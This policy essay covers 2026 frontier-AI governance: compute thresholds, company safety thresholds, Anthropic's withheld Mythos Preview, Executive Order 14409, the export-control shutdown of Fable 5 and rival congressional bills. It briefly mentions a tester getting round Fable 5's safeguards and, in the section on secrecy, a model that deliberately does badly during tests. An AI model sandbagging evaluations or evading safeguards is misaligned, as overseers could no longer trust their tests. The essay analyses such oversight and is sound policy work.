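The 10^26 threshold also missed some leading models. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, with less than 10^26 operations. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. Another Anthropic founder clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026). A commenter there pointed out that the wording allows for the possibility that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, used more.

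If so, Anthropic still counts as a frontier developer in California, since one model above the threshold is enough. But it has to publish a report with a new model only if that model is above the threshold.

The disclosure also affected an argument in Washington. On 30 November David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, objected to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 operations, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports. Sacks said that this was about a hundredth of what leading models use and would burden smaller developers. The disclosure four days later showed that most of that year's Claude models used less than ten times the proposed threshold. His worry about small companies is still reasonable. A revenue test like California's would address much of it, but would also exempt a small company with a very good model.

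### Why keep the number at all

The best argument for using training compute as a threshold is that a developer can calculate it before training begins. Tests have to wait until the model exists, and by then the developer has spent the money and someone could steal the model. Compute is also easy to calculate, and outsiders can check it to some extent from a company's chips and electricity. California's statute directs the technology department to prefer definitions that developers can apply early and simply and that others can verify.

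Those are the qualities of a good first screen, which only has to pick out models that deserve a closer look. A needless notification means only some paperwork for a developer, so *C*, the cost of a needless restriction, is tiny, and officials can set the threshold low. Tests of what the model can do could then determine whether it faces stricter rules, as the hacking test in Executive Order 14409 does. If officials use the number alone to measure danger, it will let more dangerous models through every year.

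Lowering the training-compute threshold would still leave some gaps. A developer can train a small model on a stronger model's answers, which gives the small one abilities that its own training compute doesn't reflect. A user can also get better results from a finished model by letting it work on a problem for longer.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss would show that a model had improved even if more efficient training kept its compute the same. But Kaplan points out that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit on loss could therefore miss much of the improvement that officials care about.

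*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, treats California's law mainly as a way to collect evidence for better rules. It lists which companies to cover as one of the questions still open.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

The largest developers have meanwhile written their own capability thresholds. Each describes something a model might be able to do and the safeguards the company will need if it can. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To test whether a model is close to this threshold, a company can ask novices to simulate the main steps, some with the model and some without, and compare their success rates.

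Anthropic ran a simpler trial of this kind before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It gave two groups up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The group with only the internet averaged 25%, and the group that also had the model averaged 63%. The difference is worrying, but the groups were small and a written plan is a long way from a weapon. Anthropic said it had not determined that the model had crossed its threshold, but it applied the stricter safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. The safeguards included filters that block certain questions about weapons and better protection against theft of the model.

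In July 2025, OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the model as highly capable in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Both companies acted because they could not rule out the danger. If they had demanded positive evidence, they would have waited until somebody showed that novices with the model could make a weapon. The arithmetic of the glue example supports their choice. A biological attack could kill a great many people, while the filters mostly inconvenience some biologists, so even a small probability of an attack justifies the filters. Nobody can ethically run the experiment that would settle this, so positive evidence might arrive only with an attack.

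This standard becomes weaker as models improve, because they eventually pass every test a company has and the tests can no longer rule anything out. That happened to Anthropic with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, when it had to decide whether the model could do the work of a junior AI researcher. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace a junior researcher within three months, even with better tools. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, accepted the decision to release the model with the existing safeguards but thought the process behind it was "breaking down". The criticism is fair, because if a few employees' opinions can rule out a danger, the standard depends on how cautious those employees are.

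### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic found that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at hacking that it decided not to release the model to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it instead offered the model to selected organisations, including large software companies, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own products first.

Much of the evidence was of a kind unavailable in biology, because a tester can safely run an exploit on a spare computer and see whether it works. In one test, Anthropic asked its models to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

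Withholding a model altogether does far more harm than adding filters, because the company loses sales and most people who defend computers lose a useful tool. It was therefore reasonable for Anthropic to have stronger evidence for this decision than for the one about Opus 4. But no threshold required Anthropic to withhold the model, because its policy had no formal line for hacking ability. Its managers chose its most drastic restriction using their judgement at the time, and they could have decided otherwise without breaking any published commitment.

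The restriction on models of this class lasted about two months. In June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that redirected some requests to a weaker model.

### Who checks the companies

Each of these companies has the roles of the glue maker, the toxicologist and the Product Safety Board. It designs the tests, judges the results and decides what to do, and it loses money if it decides that its product is dangerous. It can also change its own standards. In May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for the model so that it no longer required protection against employees with sophisticated means of stealing the weights. OpenAI's policy allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards.

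Companies sometimes have an interest in overstating danger, because calling a model too powerful to release may bring publicity. Some people suspected Anthropic of this with Mythos Preview. Companies also try to influence the public rules. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), Politico obtained a confidential draft in October 2026 in which Anthropic proposed that the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Those figures are close to the ones California already uses to define a catastrophe, so the proposal was not extreme, but Anthropic would be one of the first companies to benefit from a high threshold.

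Outside testers can check claims that a model is dangerous as well as claims that it is safe. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It was the first model to complete every step, and did so in three of ten attempts. Nobody was actively defending the simulated network, so the result is weaker evidence about attacks on well-guarded companies. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but could not tell how much better the model was in practice at finding them. Both results make it hard to argue that the claims of danger were only publicity.

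Such checks depend on what a company allows testers to see and publish. When METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, the company answered more than two dozen questions and did not ask for specific redactions, but much of the report's evidence was not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

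That reason may well be genuine, and the governments that kept quiet about Novichoks in the 1990s had a similar one. The effect on readers is also similar, since they have to trust METR's judgement where they could otherwise have checked its reasoning. METR did secure the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know roughly how much they are missing.

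In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The evaluators would verify its safety practices and report incidents. Because the arrangement is voluntary, Anthropic can still decide whom to admit and whether to release a model that the evaluators consider dangerous.

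## 2026: the United States restricts particular AI models

Voluntary promises leave the final decision with the company that made the model. In June 2026 the US government tried to gain influence over that decision. President Trump signed an order inviting developers to show officials their most capable models before release, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic stop offering two models.

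Both steps departed from the administration's earlier position. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the administration had spent months dismissing warnings about AI and national security, and that its attitude shifted after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed the order on 2 June. Under its text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, meaning a secret set of tests of how well a model can hack. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and to design a voluntary framework under which:

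1. a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is a covered frontier model;
2. the developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners";
3. the developer and the government can choose those partners together.

The partners are included so that they can repair their own systems before criminals get similar tools. Another part of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that might need access to covered models. So the designation is meant to give defenders a head start as well as to warn officials.

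Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, though people often describe them as a delay before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners can have the model before everyone else does.

The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, makes the "determination" after consulting other officials. The Director might decide only where the threshold lies, or also which models are above it. The wording is unclear because the preceding sentence in the original text is about setting the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) assumes the Director does both, and objects that one official would then write the standard and apply it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

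The benchmark covers only hacking. The ability to help someone make a biological weapon, which companies' own thresholds cover, would not qualify a model. The order also has no procedure for removing a model from the class, although a model that alarmed officials in June may be ordinary a year later.

Under Section 3(c), the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This partly reflects the limits of presidential power. An executive order cannot create new compulsory rules unless an existing law gives the government that power, as the policy consultant De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not use it to challenge a designation.

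The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists several ways a voluntary scheme could fail. Major developers might decline to take part, officials might set the criteria too narrowly, or 30 days might be too short to find the dangers. It also warns that a government store of sensitive details about the best models would attract spies.

### The letter of 12 June

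Anthropic had just released Fable 5 when it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The letter required the company to get a licence before any foreign person could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its two newest and most powerful models. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it turned off both models for everyone.

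Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something the general rules allow. The requirement starts at once, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before it publishes a broader rule. However, no earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

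Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, lists the two provisions that the letter cited:

- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the export control law.** This is part of the 2018 Act's section on emerging and foundational technologies, and it authorises interim controls on those that are essential to national security.
- **Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations.** This lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

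On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 and let their foreign employees, and Anthropic's, work with it. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the model for ordinary customers, stayed under export controls until the department ended the whole directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). De Mooy says the shutdown lasted 19 days.

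Other departments had no formal part in the decision to issue the order, which shut down two AI models worldwide. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review applications for export licences, even for a single sale of a sensitive machine. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told a House committee that "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the same process and that this one had not, S&P Global (2026) reported in July.

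When asked whether the bureau had analysed the models itself, Kessler said that this work belongs to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. If so, CAISI assesses the models and Lutnick decides whether to restrict them. But no CAISI assessment of Fable 5 appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the decision followed CAISI's findings, or whether CAISI had completed an assessment by then.

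### Two accounts of the evidence

Both sides accept that a tester found a way round the safeguards on Fable 5. They disagree about how much this mattered.

Rozenshtein summarises the government's account, as given by David Sacks. A "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, demonstrated the problem. Officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks thought the flaw was serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable and that the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety. He said the government turned to export controls reluctantly, as a last resort. Kessler said the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks and not on "a phone call", though he would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House.

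Anthropic replied that the tester's method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software flaws. The government had known about those flaws before the release, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. The company said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts".

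Each account has some support. Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic and sold it computing power, so it stood to lose from a shutdown and had less reason than a rival to exaggerate. But the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. If those models could do the same things, the order protected very little. The Stanford study gave the same reason for not controlling computers that buyers could get elsewhere. However, a few minor flaws in one test do not show the most that Fable 5 could do without its safeguards. An independent tester could have narrowed the dispute considerably by giving the same tasks to both companies' models.

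Critics also suspected a political motive. In February the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation the company was fighting in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June letter. These events are reason enough to want the evidence published, but they do not prove that the danger was a pretext. Two weeks after the letter, officials also asked OpenAI to hold back a model, though much more gently.

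Officials may have lifted the controls because Anthropic had fixed a serious problem or because the problem had never been serious. The harm a mistake could cause is clearer. A rule about foreigners became a ban on everyone because the company could not tell who was foreign. Rozenshtein adds that a ban on foreign employees could have kept out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

### Is using a model an export?

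American export rules cover "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Sending it abroad is an export, and so is releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States, which the rules call a "deemed export". If Anthropic gave a foreign engineer a copy of a model's weights, the rules would probably apply. An ordinary customer sends a question to Anthropic's computers, which run the model and return an answer, so the customer never receives the weights.

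Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this amounts to a release. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not one. The rules on deemed exports also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote use of software as not an export. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when the letter went out. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

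The government could respond with two arguments. First, it could argue that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability by training their own models on its answers, a practice known as distillation that Anthropic itself has often warned about. Second, it could make an argument Rozenshtein raises, that some answers might themselves be controlled technology, such as working code for an attack. Harvard Law Review replies that the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers. If only certain answers are dangerous, a working filter would be enough, so the question is again whether Anthropic's filters worked.

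The letter's geographic scope was also odd, because the rule on military intelligence covers a set of named countries, while the letter applied to Canadians as much as to Russians. Mayer Brown accepts that there was a factual basis for thinking foreign intelligence services would want these models, but knows of no precedent for using that risk to justify a worldwide licence requirement.

Going by the wording of the rules, the critics seem to have the better argument about ordinary use, and the government has a good argument about weights. The distillation argument is more serious than the comparison with object code suggests, because companies can automatically collect enormous quantities of answers. But that is a reason for Congress to change the law, and it does not show that the bureau already had the power.

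Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, took the question to court. It sued in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to cancel the directive. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the usual statute on court review, so a challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their legal powers. Legion argued that they had, and that the models were "informational materials", which a different law protects from some trade restrictions. The department lifted the controls a week later, so there was little left for the judge to cancel. Apparently, no court had ruled by early December on whether using a model is an export.

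The bureau is therefore free to make the same claim again. Mayer Brown suggests that next time, once officials know which technical features worry them, they could instead publish a control in the export list's existing temporary category for new items, so that every developer could see the limit.

### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

On 26 June, OpenAI announced its next model, GPT-5.6. It had shown the government what the model could do. At the government's request, it was releasing the model first to "a small group of trusted partners" whose names it had shared with officials. The company described the limited release as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. De Mooy reports that the restricted stage lasted two weeks.

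As far as is publicly known, OpenAI was not ordered to do this, but it had just seen a competitor lose its two best models overnight. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the executive order. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system, which fits the incentives better than the order's own description does. The difference still matters legally, because the government would have to use a disputed export power against a company that refused, and the company might win in court.

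An official confirmed at the start of August that the administration had finished the framework on time (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). But the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026).

Some companies did see the framework, but *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers of open models were largely left out of the preview, and that groups from the left and the right together called for publication. This secrecy affects competition as well as accountability, because large companies that have read the rules can plan releases around them, an advantage that small companies lack.

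The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in early November that the White House's cyber office had nonetheless declined to hand over the key documents.

According to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), the White House in October announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that by 4 December the force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Executive Order 14409 grants no power to enforce such a deadline.

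### The case for secrecy and discretion

Officials have good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A published hacking test would show attackers which skills the government thinks are most useful. A developer could also train a model on the questions, and the test would then measure the model's preparation more than its ability.

Keeping the threshold secret is harder to defend. Officials might fear that AI developers would aim just under a published limit, as Nvidia did with its chips. Those chips were still fast in ways the limits didn't cover, but a model that really is worse at hacking poses less of the danger the order is about, so the government should welcome developers aiming for that. The remaining worry is a model that does badly only during the test, and keeping the questions secret protects against that better than hiding the threshold.

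De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, and divides what is public from what is secret in much the same way. For decades the government published the encryption key lengths and computer speeds that required a licence, but kept its assessment methods secret. It could similarly publish the kinds of hacking ability that lead to a review.

The argument for discretion rests mostly on speed. Lutnick's letter took effect in hours. Congress took seven weeks to turn a discussion draft on AI into a bill, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes as fast. An official with wide powers can respond to a danger that no rule foresaw and can undo a mistake quickly. The department withdrew its June decision after 18 days. Kessler told the House committee that more regulation does not mean more national security.

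Officials who need to act quickly have good reason to do so before explaining themselves, but they should still explain later. The emergency was over on 30 June, and five months later the department had not published its evidence. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing open rules that apply equally to everyone. One Republican, Keith Self, also questioned the bureau's preference for enforcement over rules.

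### Who should test the models

By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan later revised it without Obernolte's formal support. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Celeste Maloy, a Republican, and two Democrats published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November and then a discussion draft.

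Hashim and colleagues find the same basic structure in all three proposals. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would arrange testing of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. None of the proposals would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in who does the testing and how much it takes to block a model.

| Scheme | Assessor | Decider | When the government can stop a model |
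|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal officials, with a classified benchmark | NSA Director | Never, under the order itself |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Commerce Secretary | When catastrophe is imminent (July version) |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Regulator in the Commerce Department | Until it approves the release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary | When the model seems unacceptably dangerous |
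| Federation of American Scientists' plan | Federally funded research centres | Federal agencies | As under the order |

Private verifiers have a conflict of interest if the companies they test also pay them. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff calls for verifiers who are "truly independent" and work inside the companies. Hardly any such firms exist yet, so Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* recommends that the government do the testing first and gradually hand it to approved private firms if a healthy market develops.

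The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) adds that because there are only about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private system built from scratch. The small number of companies makes this persuasive, though each can release several models a year. The institute also warns that a requirement for government testing can only be as effective as CAISI's staff and equipment allow. If the centre can't keep up, either releases will be delayed or the tests will become superficial.

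The Federation of American Scientists proposes a middle course, in which federally funded research centres would assess the models and the agencies that run the benchmark would keep the final decision. Centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute already work on cyber security for those agencies. They have secure buildings and qualified staff, and don't depend on money from AI developers. This arrangement would be quick to set up and would separate the assessor from the decider. It would give less protection against government pressure, because the same agencies pay for the centres' work.

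The FRONTIER Act has the clearest written test for danger. The July text, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident of certain kinds that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. Anthropic's leaked proposal used the same figures. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) says the Act applied only to developers that had trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic disclosed in December that it had trained most of its 2026 models with less computing than that, which is a reason to reconsider how the Act defines the developers it covers.

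Unlike the revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act draft would set federal safety standards. It would also make developers liable when their models harm others through unintended actions. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require human oversight of their development, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. This extends the idea of designation, because the government could restrict how a company builds its next model before there is a model to test.

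Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls that proposal much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is today. A company that has been through an arbitrary shutdown has a fair reason to want limits on the government's power, but it also has a commercial reason, and we cannot tell from the bill's text which mattered more.

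### Time limits, appeals and publication

De Mooy sets out five questions that a developer, a customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer about any review of AI models:

1. What makes a model subject to review?
2. How long can the review last, and what happens when the time runs out?
3. Who decides which organisations get early access, and by what criteria?
4. What can a developer do if it thinks the decision is wrong?
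5. What will the public learn, and when?

Her answer to the second is a fixed maximum period, after which the developer could release the model. Officials who wanted more time would have to name a law that allows it and give their reasons. The July version of the FRONTIER Act also limited emergency orders. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, a provisional order would lapse after about 45 days and a final one would generally last up to 90 days, but the Commerce Secretary could renew it. Renewal weakens the limit, as it did when Congress kept extending the temporary ban on fentanyl variants. The June letter to Anthropic set no end date, so the shutdown could have continued as long as the department wanted.

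Early access has had the least attention. De Mooy reports that about 100 organisations had it in the summer of 2026, with no published criteria for choosing them. A hospital that gets a model early can find its own weaknesses before an attacker does, but other hospitals have to wait. Publishing criteria would not reveal how to attack anyone, and the Federation of American Scientists wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, to publish criteria based on what an organisation does.

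A developer needs to know the reasons for a decision before challenging it. De Mooy wants officials to explain in writing the evidence and the standard they applied, with only narrow deletions for security, and wants a different authority to hear the appeal. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise "strong government oversight and due process" in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Someone will have to decide whether a model stays off the market during an appeal. Keeping it off during a long appeal could harm a company nearly as much as losing, but allowing it on the market would leave the emergency power with little effect.

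The bills' disclosure requirements apply mainly to companies and cover such things as safety plans and incidents. De Mooy is more concerned with what the government discloses. She asks for yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and what resulted, and for prompt notice whenever officials restrict a model. If they failed to report, an inspector general or Congress would be notified. In 2026 the government was moving toward less disclosure. Days after Trump signed the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models.

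### The case against licensing

The FRONTIER Act would let a company release a model unless officials stopped it, while the MONITOR Act would make the company wait for their approval. This reverses who bears the consequences when officials do nothing. Officials would have the same reason to hesitate over releasing a model as over delisting a drug. Delaying a model that can find software flaws would also keep it from defenders, who could use it to improve security.

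Licensing can also protect large companies from small ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that OpenAI openly called for licences for powerful models around the time of the first AI Safety Summit in 2023. Start-ups cannot afford a department to deal with regulators, as leading developers can. The federal government later opposed state AI laws partly because it feared that too much regulation would discourage development. An American licensing rule also does not directly bind a foreign laboratory that publishes its model's weights, so strict rules may only ensure that the most capable freely available models come from other countries.

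These objections apply more strongly to requiring a licence for every advanced model than to letting the government stop a model that tests have shown to be dangerous. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued days before the June letter that the government should be able to block a model if outside testing finds unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. Opponents of licensing also have to account for the summer of 2026, when the government restricted models without a licensing system. Companies faced most of the disadvantages of a licence, including delay and uncertainty, with none of the published criteria or rights of appeal that usually come with one.

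A statute would take time to replace that arrangement. Under the SAFE AI Act draft, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. None of the three proposals had become law by early December 2026. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs.
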